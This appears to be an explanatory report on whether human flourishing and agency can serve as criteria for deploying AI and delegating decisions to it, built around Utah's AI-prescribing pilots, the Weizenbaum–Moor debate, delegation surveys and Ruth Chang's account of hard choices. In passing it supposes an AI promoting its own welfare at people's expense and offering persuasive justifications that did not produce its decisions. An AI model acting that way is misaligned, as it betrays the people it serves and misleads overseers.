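# Human flourishing and human agency as criteria for deploying AI systems and delegating decisions to them

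## What is being decided, and what a criterion has to do

Philosophers, churches, companies and campaigners have proposed human flourishing and human agency as standards for judging uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The first standard is whether a use of AI helps people live good lives, and the second is whether it leaves them able to direct those lives. Technical progress does not settle either question, because handing a decision to an AI system can be a mistake even if the system decides well.

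A skin clinic might use software that picks an acne treatment based on photographs of a patient's face and some medical history. The clinic's managers must decide whether the software may send prescriptions to the pharmacy on its own or a doctor must approve each one first. Regulators in Utah faced much the same choice in 2026, when they let the company Nolla Health test an app that prescribes acne creams to adults, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

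### Four questions about one piece of software

A case like this raises four questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether anyone can build the system. Nolla has built one, with software that picks from a fixed set of treatment pathways and cannot devise its own prescriptions.

Whether the system works is a question of competence, meaning how well a decision-maker, human or machine, makes a given kind of decision. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. This is decent but limited evidence, because it doesn't measure whether patients' skin cleared or how serious the disagreements were. In the remaining cases, clinicians may have simply preferred a similar cream, or some recommendations may have been unsafe, such as a cream that a pregnant patient should not use.

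Deploying a system means putting it into use with real people or in a real institution, and whether to do so depends on more than the system's competence. It also depends on who the patients are, what care they would get otherwise, what the company does with their photographs, who pays when a treatment does harm, and the price. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives Nolla's price as $4.99 a month to start. Luis Wenus, the company's chief executive, argues that AI will matter most in health care where it reaches people who would otherwise go without. If he is right, the software need not match a good dermatologist to be worth deploying, because for some patients the alternative is no treatment.

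Wenus's argument does not by itself show that the software should have authority over the decision. A doctor could approve the software's choices for patients hundreds of miles away, and those patients would still get their cream. To justify removing the doctor, someone has to show that, for these patients and this list of drugs, the doctor's limited time is what delays treatment or that the approval adds nothing.

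### Advice and delegation

Delegating a decision to a system means giving it the authority to settle a matter, in full or within set limits. A system that only advises may have enormous influence, but a person still settles the matter. A quick test is whether the decision takes effect if every human involved does nothing. For example, a system with delegated authority to prescribe a drug would send out the prescription, while an advisory system's recommendation would wait in a queue until someone acted on it.

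Utah's pilot crosses that line partway through. At first, physicians approve every prescription in advance, but later they only review what the software has already issued. Even if the code, the drugs and the success rate stay the same, physicians can no longer stop a mistake before it reaches the patient and can only find it afterwards.

A doctor's name on a prescription does not show that the doctor made the decision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises the pilot, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that every prescription goes out under a human physician's licence. This holds even once the software is issuing prescriptions that no physician has yet seen. The arrangement keeps a physician answerable for decisions that the physician did not make.

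The word "delegate" is not a reliable sign of delegation either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on an earlier pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, describes an app that renews existing prescriptions as a way of "safely delegating these repetitive tasks to AI". But the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) confirms that a physician was still approving every renewal in April 2026. In the sense used here, Utah had deployed the app but had not yet delegated anything to it.

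### Flourishing and agency

Flourishing means that a person's life is going well in all its main respects, including the conditions around it. This is broader than happiness or health. For an acne patient, it includes clear skin, but also money, friendships and the confidence to leave the house, so a treatment that clears the patient's skin but ruins their finances may not have helped them flourish.

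Agency is the ability to form one's own aims, act on them and affect what happens. A patient who can only accept or refuse the cream has less agency over the treatment than one who can also find out why the software chose it and reach a person who can change that choice.

A decision can promote a person's flourishing without protecting their agency, or the reverse. A patient might recover faster under software that gives them no say, and a patient who is free to choose any treatment might choose one that doesn't help. The two criteria can also overlap, since many people would count having a say in one's own life as part of a good life. Anyone who uses both has to avoid counting the same loss twice.

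Institutions with little else in common have taken up human flourishing, human agency or both. *AI and Flourishing Initiative* (Teubner) describes a Harvard University programme that examines AI's effects across six dimensions of flourishing, from planetary to spiritual well-being. Pope Leo XIV, in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* of May 2026, proposed asking whether uses of AI help people "to become more humane and fraternal". Case and VanderWeele, in *Grandeur of Humanity in the Age of AI*, treat the Pope's term "integral human development" as another name for flourishing. In September 2026 Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own models, which aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. In March 2026 a coalition of American campaign groups published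 a list of principles, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which uses both words and addresses delegation directly.

The declaration came out of several workshops and a meeting in New Orleans that January. It has 33 principles under five themes, from human control of AI to the legal liability of the companies that make it. Hardin (2026) lists the supporters in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, and they are an unusual mix. They include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation; the Congress of Christian Leaders; the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon; and Susan Rice, a former US National Security Advisor. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also endorsed it. In polling on the principles, 83% of respondents agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI.

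The preamble calls for those who wield technological power to answer to human needs in support of human flourishing. The title of the fourth theme includes both agency and liberty, and its principles cover privacy, free speech and a ban on legal personhood for AI. They also demand that AI systems "empower, rather than enfeeble their users". A principle under another theme warns against development that would irreversibly limit humanity's agency over its future. On delegation, the text reads: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems."

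### Four requirements

A criterion is a standard that sorts proposed uses into acceptable and unacceptable, or better and worse. The rest of this report uses four requirements to judge criteria. The list is a practical choice, and someone else might draw it up a little differently.

A criterion has to rank some proposals that people might actually make above others, though it need not draw a sharp line between them. "AI in medicine should benefit patients" does not do this, because a clinic manager who is keen on AI and a doctor who is suspicious of it could both agree with the statement and still disagree about whether to use AI.

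Different assessors also have to reach similar verdicts when they apply the criterion. Suppose a company reviewer, a dermatologist and a patients' group all get the same file on the acne software. If each reaches the verdict one would have guessed from their role, the criterion has contributed very little. Anyone can check this by having people score the same cases separately and counting how often they agree. Agreement isn't enough, though, because assessors would almost always agree if the rule were to approve any app with a blue logo.

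Evidence has to be able to change the verdict, and it helps if assessors commit beforehand to what would change it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does this by setting benchmarks for a pilot in advance. If a company misses one, its progress to lighter supervision stops, and it does not get a longer timetable.

A flat prohibition can meet the requirement, because evidence still bears on whether a particular case falls under it. Case and VanderWeele report that the encyclical rules out ever automating lethal force. No data on a weapon's accuracy would change the mind of someone who holds to that rule, but evidence about whether a soldier really took the decision to fire would help show whether the ban covers the weapon.

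The last requirement is a rule for conflicts between values. Suppose the clinic finds that unsupervised software halves the wait for treatment, but also that patients can no longer get anyone to explain or revisit the choice. Telling the managers to consider both doesn't help, since they were already doing that. They could make the criterion usable by ranking one value above the other, by setting a minimum level in one part of life and ruling that no gain elsewhere can make up for falling below it, or by naming a person who has to weigh the two and give reasons.

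Narrow, countable things tend to fit the four requirements best. The rate at which physicians agree with the software, for example, does well on all four (a single number has no parts that could conflict), but a clinic could apply it for years without learning whether anyone's life was going better. A criterion can therefore be usable and still be the wrong one. Flourishing and agency are much closer to what people care about, but much harder to apply.

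### Ideals, conditions and factors

An ideal gives direction but, unlike a criterion, does not sort cases. A standard's name doesn't show which of the two it is. The Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, on its page for *Magnifica Humanitas*, calls human dignity "the criterion to orient technical progress", but orienting is what ideals do. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, more exactly called the Pro-Human AI Declaration a "North Star". Its signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles.

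The principle that humans should choose whether and how to delegate is an ideal, and it settles only who chooses. The clinic's managers are human, so they comply with it whether they hand prescribing over to the software or refuse.

Some of the declaration's 33 principles do sort cases quite well. The one on deceptive identity would rule out an acne app that passed itself off as a doctor, and another would hold medical software to a professional's duties, including informed consent. The main thing the declaration lacks is a rule for conflicts. It calls human control "non-negotiable", which seems to put it above everything else, but it doesn't rank the rest. At the clinic, the preamble's hope of better health for all could easily conflict with the principle against enfeeblement if doctors who use the software lose the ability to treat ordinary acne themselves. A coalition this wide may have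 had to leave such conflicts unresolved, because people who disagree about most of politics can agree on general aims long before they could agree on how to rank them.

A standard that does sort cases can serve as a necessary condition or as a factor. A proposal must meet a necessary condition whatever its other merits. Assessors weigh a factor along with others, so a proposal that does poorly on it can make up for that elsewhere.

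Utah's AI office uses both. Before a pilot like Nolla's can apply to move beyond advance approval, physicians must have agreed with the software in at least 95% of cases, and the software must not have missed a single "hard stop", a sign that it should block the case or pass it to a human. Greater convenience can't make up for an agreement rate of 94%. Meeting the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it only allows the company to apply. The office treats harm, by contrast, as a factor. Its staff are less willing to test a use at all if a wrong answer would be more harmful or harder to undo. But they don't permanently rule out any use, and they ask for more evidence as the risk rises.

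Flourishing and agency can each serve as a necessary condition or as one factor to weigh, and the choice changes the verdict. Case and VanderWeele's essay includes the claim that the test of AI is whether it deepens people's thinking, makes their work more just and their love more faithful. If all three are necessary conditions, the acne app fails because it has no bearing on how faithfully anyone loves. If they are only factors, they have little bearing on the app, and the decision depends on other considerations. This ambiguity is a minor fault in an essay about an encyclical, but a clinic would have to resolve it before using the test.

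The choice is more pressing for agency. If the clinic's managers make agency a necessary condition, the patient must be able to reach a person with the power to change the prescription before they even consider waiting times. If they make it a factor, a short enough wait could outweigh the loss of access to that person. Two managers could agree on every fact about the software, and agree that agency matters, and still vote differently only because one treats it as a necessary condition and the other as a factor.

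## Whether a system can decide well, and whether it should be given the decision

Managers who agree that the acne software works can still disagree about letting it prescribe, and people have argued over the same question for fifty years. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should keep some decisions from computers even where computers would get them right. The philosopher James Moor replied in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that evidence should determine what computers can do well, and he defended only one absolute ban.

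### Weizenbaum's case

Weizenbaum had seen how readily people confide in a machine through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s to hold typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's words into questions. If someone complained about "everybody", the program could ask who in particular they were thinking of (Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). Users quickly became attached to it, which startled Weizenbaum. According to *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), others hailed the program as a foundation for electronic therapy that would reach far more patients than the few available therapists. Nolla's chief executive makes much the same case for the acne app.

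*Computer Power and Human Reason* separates deciding from choosing. In Just Tech's summary of the book, deciding is a computation that someone could eventually program, while choosing takes judgment, which can draw on emotion and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. For example, working out which of two flats costs less per square metre is deciding, while settling whether to leave an ailing parent for a better job in another city is choosing.

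In his most quoted passage, reproduced in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), Weizenbaum accepted that computers could do some of the work of judges and psychiatrists and might sometimes reach correct verdicts. But he thought they would inevitably do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", and concluded that the limits on using computers are ethical. Since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, he argued, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

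Weizenbaum's argument about wisdom depends on a shortcoming that engineers might one day fix, as he acknowledged by writing "now". His argument about bases would hold however accurate the computer became, because it rests on his view that a computer learns about the world in a different way from a person. He stressed in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), an answer to a hostile review by a fellow AI researcher, that he put no upper limit on a computer's intelligence. But he thought that intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs. For example, a judge who sends a parent to prison has some idea from life of what the separation will be like, which a computer could get at best from written accounts.

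Weizenbaum opposed computer psychotherapy even if it "cured" people, pointing out that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders. He feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that this would greatly harm human culture. Researchers could test for at least the first effect by following patients who use such programs, but he stated his fear as a belief and gave no evidence for it in his reply.

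Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarized the book as arguing that because it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and computers can never fully understand human problems, it is wrong to give computers tasks that need such understanding. Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on medical software, doubted the first premise because people sometimes want to be treated as anonymous, as when they vote. He also found Weizenbaum's guidelines incomplete. One was to renounce projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, but Buchanan thought almost any interesting research would have unforeseeable ones. Weizenbaum's fallback was that each person should consult their conscience, but Buchanan noted that this doesn't reassure anyone who can't know another person's conscience.

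Angus was much more sympathetic but had a related complaint, that the book explains what is wrong with calculation without ever explaining what judgment is. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use "tasks that demand wisdom" as a criterion. One doctor might say that picking an acne cream from a short list needs no wisdom. Another, who has seen teenagers miserable over a few spots, might disagree, and the book gives them no way to settle it.

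### Moor's reply

Moor first asks whether computers make decisions at all. In a narrow sense, deciding is just arriving at a course of action, which a coin toss can do. In a broader sense, it includes finding the options and weighing them. Moor's example of the broader sense is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead and scored each position with a formula that weighted features of the board. The program adjusted the weights as it played more games, and it eventually beat a human champion.

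Moor distinguishes the ability to decide from the power to decide. In his view, the objection that only a computer's users really decide confuses the two. Plenty of people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only the person elected has the power to make them. Similarly, the acne software may be able to choose a cream, but it has no power to prescribe one until someone gives it that power.

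Moor treats a computer's competence at a given task as an empirical question. The kind of evidence needed depends on how clear the standards for the decision are. When they are clear, anyone can mark each decision or series of decisions correct or incorrect. If someone keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters whether they can explain how. When the standards are fuzzy, at least some decisions are hard to mark, such as a professor's grades or a person's choice of career, so the reasons given for them matter more.

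Moor thought computers could show competence under fuzzy standards too. His example was MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to advise doctors on antibiotics and could explain how it reached its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its treatment recommendations acceptable. Nolla's agreement rate is the same kind of evidence, though for a different and probably easier task.

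Moor then turns to Weizenbaum's claim that computers are outsiders to human affairs. He replies that outsiders may lack information, but an informed outsider can be competent. A foreign doctor may treat the people of a remote village better than anyone who lives there, and a computer may be very good at treating infections even though it has never had one. He also points out that the "bases" of a computer's decisions could mean two things. They could be the computer's inner workings, but people often trust each other's decisions without knowing much about what goes on in each other's heads. They could also be the justifications a computer could give, which might turn out to be excellent.

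The point about outsiders is only a partial answer to Weizenbaum, who had already granted that computers might reach correct verdicts. The point about "bases" is better, but a system's stated justification may not be what produced its decision, and current language models can write a persuasive defence of almost any verdict. Under fuzzy standards, where justifications are much of the evidence, a system could look competent mainly because it writes well. Moor's reply also doesn't address the view that some decisions belong to people as a matter of dignity, even when the machine's reasons are good.

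### Three rejected rules and one ban

Even a competent computer might be the wrong one to decide, so Moor tries out three general rules and finds a counterexample to each.

People may want to make certain medical decisions themselves, but Moor argues that if a computer could make them far better, the lives saved could outweigh the freedom and pleasure of deciding. A computer that told people which shoe to put on first, however, would be a pointless intrusion.

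It can be right to let computers make decisions that people make more competently. Some factory jobs and long space flights, for example, are so boring or dangerous that sparing people from them is worth somewhat worse decisions.

The third rule, which Moor thinks sounds the most reasonable, is that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. He imagines computer-driven cars that greatly reduce deaths, but whose accident rate rises sharply when passengers override them. In that case, he argues, it would be better not to let people override the cars.

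If the counterexamples work, none of the three rules is a necessary condition for delegating a decision, though all three can still be factors. The car example also supports less than it seems to, because there are two kinds of override. A city could stop passengers from grabbing the wheel and still keep the power to take every car off the road. Moor also assumes, for the sake of the example, that people make things worse when they override machines, but whether they do is an empirical question.

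Moor himself thinks people should treat computer decision-making as an instrument and use it where it better serves their goals and values. He therefore proposes only one ban, that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are or how to rank them. These include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. People judge everything else by these goals and have no further standard for judging the goals themselves, so a computer that could change them might, for example, promote its own welfare at people's expense. Moor expected the ban to rule out very little, because basic goals stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them.

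Moor and Weizenbaum are closer on responsibility. Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that no human would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says" (quoted by Berry). Moor agreed that a computer can't be held morally or legally responsible, and concluded that people must keep asking how anyone has shown that the computer is competent and why, given their values, it is better for a computer to decide than a person.

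### Goals that someone has to interpret

Moor's ban is hard to follow because goals don't specify how to apply them. People seldom stop caring about suffering, but they weigh it against other things every day. Suppose a stronger acne cream clears the skin faster but irritates it more. Software with the goal of clearing skin "without undue irritation" needs a threshold for what counts as undue. If it learns that threshold from past prescriptions, the threshold determines how comfort is weighed against appearance for thousands of patients, and possibly no one at the clinic chose it.

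Samuel gave his checkers program the goal of winning, and the program learned how much weight to give each feature of the board. That was harmless in checkers, because a program with bad weights soon lost games. When a program learns how much weight to give a patient's comfort, there is no win or loss to show whether it has the weight right.

If the ban covers every ranking of one value against another, it rules out a large share of decisions under fuzzy standards, which are often fuzzy because values conflict. If it covers only open changes to humanity's ultimate goals, almost no proposed use of AI would break it. A more useful version would require people to rank the values for each kind of case beforehand, and the system to pass unforeseen conflicts to a person. The clinic's doctors could decide, for example, that nobody with mild acne gets a cream that often causes severe irritation.

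Such rules are harder to write for more open-ended tasks. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind distinguish narrow tasks with strict specifications from open-ended ones, where an AI agent may break up an objective and pursue sub-goals of its own. At the extreme, they write, delegation would require trusting the agent with moral decisions, which people may never choose to permit, because today's agents are severely lacking at such decisions. That reason would no longer apply if agents improved, whereas Moor's ban applies even to competent computers.

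A system can also change people's values without being given any decision about values. Weizenbaum worried that computer therapy might teach patients to see themselves as objects. Moor's ban would not apply to this, because it would be a side effect of the conversations.

### What has changed since 1979

Moor thought it was still unknown whether computers would ever match people at most intellectual activities. They now do at many of them. He gave a pun about Christopher Columbus having "global recognition" as an example of what computers couldn't handle, and any good chatbot can now explain it. AI systems also write complex software and have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Their clearest successes are in work with definite standards, such as whether a proof is valid. Competence is harder to establish where standards are fuzzy, for the reasons Moor gave.

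This progress weakens Weizenbaum's argument about wisdom. In 1976 a critic could say that computers would do a judge's job badly and also that they shouldn't do it, and the first claim made the second easy to accept. Now critics often have to defend the second claim without the first. Acting on it is also riskier. Refusing to let a computer make medical decisions did patients little harm when no computer could make them well, but once one can, refusing may lead to deaths. The progress doesn't affect the logic of the argument about bases, which doesn't depend on the verdicts being wrong.

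Moor's empirical approach looks good in hindsight, because he refused to rule out abilities that computers later acquired. But he spent most of his paper on competence. Where that question is settled, the decision to delegate depends mostly on his second question, whether a computer would serve people's values better. He offered little help for cases where those values conflict or where people disagree about them.

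### Lists of what makes a task fit to delegate

More recent researchers have studied which features of a task make people willing to delegate it. For *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) drew up 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to reading bedtime stories, and paid people on an online job marketplace to rate one each. The survey covered four factors: how motivated someone would be to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and their trust in the AI. Depending on the version of the survey, respondents imagined either doing the task themselves or asking someone else to do it. Respondents then chose a level of AI involvement, from 1 (a human alone) to 4 (AI alone).

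No task averaged 3.5 or more, so respondents showed no overall preference for fully automating any of them. The most common answer was 2, where a person leads and the AI assists. Scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3, reading a bedtime story to one's child 1.8, and explaining a cancer diagnosis and treatment options to a patient 1.4. These averages are rough because each comes from about five people.

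Trust, meaning the belief that the AI could do the task reliably, correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 in the first version of the survey and 0.59 in the second. Risk had no statistically significant correlation after correction for the number of tests. The survey therefore largely recorded what people in 2019 thought AI could do, and their answers might be quite different now.

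In a larger Stanford study, *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations, and asked 52 AI experts what the technology could do. They used a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1 the AI handles a task entirely on its own, at H3 a person and an AI work as equal partners, and at H5 the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

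On average, workers wanted automation for 46.1% of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. In the arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1%. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The researchers also sorted tasks by whether workers wanted them automated and whether AI could do them. A "red light" task, for example, is one that AI could do but workers would rather keep. When the researchers matched start-ups funded by the investment firm Y Combinator to the tasks, 41% of the matches were with tasks workers had little wish to automate, so those companies seem to pay little attention to what workers want.

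Shao and colleagues asked workers how much they would need to collaborate with the AI "to complete this task effectively", so despite its name, the scale doesn't measure agency in the sense of being able to form aims and act on them. If AI gets better at a task, the accurate rating falls towards H1, even if the worker still cares just as much about having a say in it. The expert ratings are also dated, because the experts placed mathematicians at H5 in early 2025, before AI began proving major open problems.

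Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of tasks. Several are practical, such as cost and duration. The most relevant to whether to delegate are how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can undo the result, how easily someone can verify it, and to what extent success is a matter of preference. Verifiability is close to Moor's idea of clear standards. If a result is too subjective or too costly to verify, they propose splitting the task until each piece can be checked.

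Splitting a task into parts works well for software, but it can leave out the hard part of a human decision. A doctor could divide an acne consultation into grading the spots, checking for allergies and working out a dose, and someone else could verify each part. But those parts might not include the question of whether an anxious fifteen-year-old patient would be better off without treatment.

The framework mostly calls for delegators to balance competing aims according to their own constraints and preferences. In the acne case, the clinic is the delegator, so the patient's preferences count only if the clinic decides they should.

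### Why preferences don't settle it

The surveys are useful evidence about what people would lose or gain if machines took over their tasks. Someone who enjoys a task may lose part of a good life, while someone who hates it may gain. But there are several reasons not to base policy directly on the results.

The people who do a task may not be the ones it affects most. Shao and colleagues give the example of a financial manager approving or rejecting loans. If every financial manager in America wanted software to do this, their preference would be no evidence of whether loan applicants should accept it. A manager may even want to hand over the decision because facing the applicant is unpleasant, and that unpleasantness could be a reason for the manager to keep it.

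Preferences also depend on beliefs that may be wrong. If a patient turns down a diagnostic system because they think it is unreliable, evidence could show that they are mistaken. Evidence of reliability wouldn't answer a patient who wants a doctor to break bad news, however well a machine might do it. A single rating from 1 to 4 doesn't separate these two kinds of reason. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that worry about losing their jobs may affect some workers' answers.

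People also disagree a great deal. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Lubars and Tan found 0.063 for tasks people would do themselves and 0.174 for tasks they would ask someone else to do. Cleaning one's house and breaking up with one's partner were among the most contentious tasks. Each household can make its own choice about cleaning, but a court or a benefits office has to adopt one procedure for everyone, including those who would have chosen differently.

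Lubars and Tan say they want to inform the public and AI researchers rather than dictate a direction for technology. That is a sensible use of such surveys. If people strongly prefer not to delegate a decision to AI, a clinic or an employer has a reason to find out what they are afraid of losing, and sometimes the answer will justify not delegating it.

### Where "can" and "should" run together

Critics can fairly object to treating a system's competence as a technical question that engineers can answer before anyone considers the ethical question of whether it should be given the decision, because the two questions overlap.

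A system's competence is part of the moral case for letting it decide. Moor's first counterexample depends on this, since saving many more lives is a strong reason to let a computer decide, and the reason gets stronger as the computer improves. Judging competence also requires values. To measure how well the acne software decides, someone first has to say whether a good decision is one that clears the skin fastest, irritates it least or pleases the patient most. Software could score well on the first measure and badly on the third.

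Building a system also affects whether people decide to use it. Once a company has paid for software and trained its staff on it, leaving it unused looks wasteful. Moor warned that economic incentives could stop people from asking his two questions at all. Angus argues more broadly that having a tool leads people to think of further uses for it and makes some alternatives harder to pursue. He cites the social critic Ivan Illich, who observed that motor traffic had left people with fewer chances to walk. Similarly, a clinic can't easily go back to having doctors approve prescriptions once it no longer employs enough of them.

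Weizenbaum would refuse some projects at the outset. Buchanan objected that this would give up what we learn by finding out what computers can do. Both have a point, but a clinic can take a middle course by running a trial, agreeing beforehand on what would end it, and keeping enough doctors to carry on without the software.

Delegation can also change how well people compare with machines. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who hand over routine work lose practice at it, and that junior staff may never acquire the skill. They suggest sometimes giving people tasks that an AI could have done, so that people remain able to judge its work. Without such practice, a clinic that compares its doctors with the software after five years may find that the software now outperforms them only because the doctors have got worse. The clinic could detect this only if it had measured how well the doctors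 prescribed before the software took over.

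## Decisions said to belong to people however good the system is

Suppose the clinic has kept up its doctors' skills, tested them fairly against the software, and found that the software prescribes better. Moor would allow the clinic to hand over the decision if doing so serves people's values. Weizenbaum thought people should keep certain decisions anyway, and later writers have defended similar conclusions without relying on the machine making mistakes.

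### Choices with no best option

A student choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy might know everything relevant about both and still find neither better. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) argues that options like these are often not equally good, and she tests this by adding a small improvement to one of them. If the careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. But a student who was torn before may well still be torn, in which case law is neither better than philosophy, nor worse, nor equally good. Chang says that such options are "on a par", and that this is what makes a choice hard.

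On her account, a difference in value can favour one option or neither, and it can have some size or none. The difference between equal options favours neither and has no size, while the difference between options on a par favours neither but still has some size, because they are good in very different ways while being roughly as good overall. So parity, unlike equality, allows apple pie to be on a par with lemon sorbet, and the sorbet to be on a par with pie and whipped cream, even though the pie is better with the cream.

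The facts about the two careers can't settle the student's choice, but Chang thinks the student can settle it by making a commitment. Committing to the intellectual excitement of philosophy creates a new reason to choose it, and may make philosophy the career the student has most reason to pursue. Someone else could commit to the security of law and be just as rational. In Chang's view, people partly make themselves who they are through such choices.

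According to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang accepts that machines can predict our commitments but denies that a prediction can replace a commitment. For example, an app might predict, almost perfectly, which career each student would commit to, and enrol them in it. Even if the app were right about a student, that student would not have made the commitment, and so would lack the reason that making it would have created.

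Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, uses this idea to argue that people should keep the decisions in which their options are on a par. A person who lets an AI choose between accountancy and music for them gives up the chance to decide whether to be someone who puts security before art. Kozlovski rejects the size of the stakes as the test, because people already let software trade shares and drive cars. He also rejects the distinction between personal and impersonal decisions, because if there were a correct answer about which job is ideal for someone, it would be absurd for them to ignore it just because the decision was personal.

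Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes hard choices from big ones. Marrying the person one loves is a big choice but may be easy, while a small choice, such as whether to holiday in Italy or Ethiopia, may be hard. Goodman thinks AI should make many of the decisions people now make, including some with serious consequences.

Chang doesn't want to ban machines from making decisions either. In *Human in the Loop!*, she doubts that anyone could enforce a ban worldwide, and points out that banks have used algorithms for years to decide who gets a mortgage. She would rather have machines recognise hard choices and hand them to a person. In an interview with Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), she called this expensive but necessary if AI is to act in line with human values.

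### Is hardness the right test?

The argument works only if hard choices have no best answer. A minority of philosophers think there is always a best answer, but people can't find it. If they are right, a well-informed system might find it, and the student would have much less reason to insist on choosing. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, rejects this view and reports that most philosophers in the field do too.

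Even if Chang is right about parity, it is an odd guide to which decisions people should keep. By her own account, choosing a hairstyle or a toaster can be a hard choice, yet few people would lose much agency if software chose their toaster. Wang's example is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, where picking at random seems fine. Chang says that how the options compare never makes a coin flip permissible in a hard choice, though she leaves room for other grounds, such as saving time. Kozlovski shows that high stakes aren't enough to make a decision worth keeping, but not that the stakes are irrelevant.

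Chang also allows people to "drift" in a hard choice, for example by going into law because it is the safest path or because it will please their parents. She considers this rational, since the reasons don't favour the other option. But if a student is allowed to drift into law to please their parents, it isn't obvious why they shouldn't be allowed to drift into whatever the app suggests. Chang could reply that the drifter still chooses intentionally. That would be a good objection to an app that enrols students without asking, but not to one whose suggestions they accept without much thought.

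The argument also changes when a decision mainly affects other people. Wang describes a study of how to allocate donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers across the country helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but longer journeys can damage the organs. Researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and ruled out any that another policy matched on every measure and beat on at least one. Choosing among the rest meant doing better on one measure and worse on another, so the researchers left that choice to policymakers. Once policymakers choose a policy, an algorithm can apply it to thousands of decisions, ranking the patients for each liver that becomes available.

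Goodman treats fairness the same way. He thinks some competing definitions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one before engineers can build it into a system.

Getting a machine to notice a hard choice by itself is more difficult. Wang argues that AI agents designed to optimise cannot do it. An agent that combines its objectives into a single score will always rank one option above the other or rate them equal. An agent that lists every option not beaten on all counts does no better, because it can't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one. In Wang's example, a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, both options make the list because the cake option is better on one count. Large language models can at least say that a choice is hard, and Wang treats them separately.

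The acne clinic could avoid this problem, because its doctors already know one of the hard choices their patients face. The software could ask each patient whether they prefer a gentle cream that works slowly or a harsh one that works fast, and then choose the product.

A judge's hard choices are less straightforward. Suppose a judge is torn between a sentence that would help a young man reform and one a year longer that would deter others, and that the two are on a par. Two judges could commit to different sentences, and on Chang's view both would be rational. But the young man would serve the extra year, so the chance to shape one's own character is a poor reason for a judge to want discretion here, even though it is a good reason to choose one's own career.

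### Someone to bear the weight

A different argument for keeping human judges is based on what they owe the defendant. Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that something goes wrong when AI makes certain life-changing decisions, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

She argues that everyone is entitled to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people owe each other simply as human moral agents. When someone with a duty of care makes a high-stakes decision about a person, she says, this respect requires the decision-maker to "bear the moral weight" of it, which means endorsing the judgment as their own while knowing what it will mean for that person's life. She holds that AI can't do this because it has no self-awareness or emotions and isn't vulnerable in the ways people are. She concludes that a defendant sentenced to life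 by software has been denied this respect, however accurate the sentence, and that people have a right to a human decision in at least some such cases.

Susienka limits the argument to relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctors and patients, judges and defendants, and fellow citizens. The last of these covers almost everyone. One of her examples is a person denied coverage for a life-saving treatment, who may never have met anyone at the insurer. If shared citizenship is enough to create the duty there, the limit excludes very little, and whether a decision belongs to people depends mostly on how serious it is. Susienka leaves it to public debate to settle which decisions qualify.

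Her argument also requires more than a human signature. A judge who gets through forty minor cases in a morning and barely looks up has made every decision but hasn't borne much weight. A defender of AI could say that software takes away nothing these defendants were getting. Susienka could answer that the court should hire more judges. That is a fair reply if the court can do so, but people whose cases come up this year need a decision before new judges are hired.

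She is less convincing when she objects to statistics. She writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", and that people deserve a judgment about their own case rather than a report on others like them. But a patient learns something very useful when a doctor says that an operation succeeds for nine patients in ten. The patient can reasonably ask the doctor to also find out whether anything about their own case makes the figure misleading.

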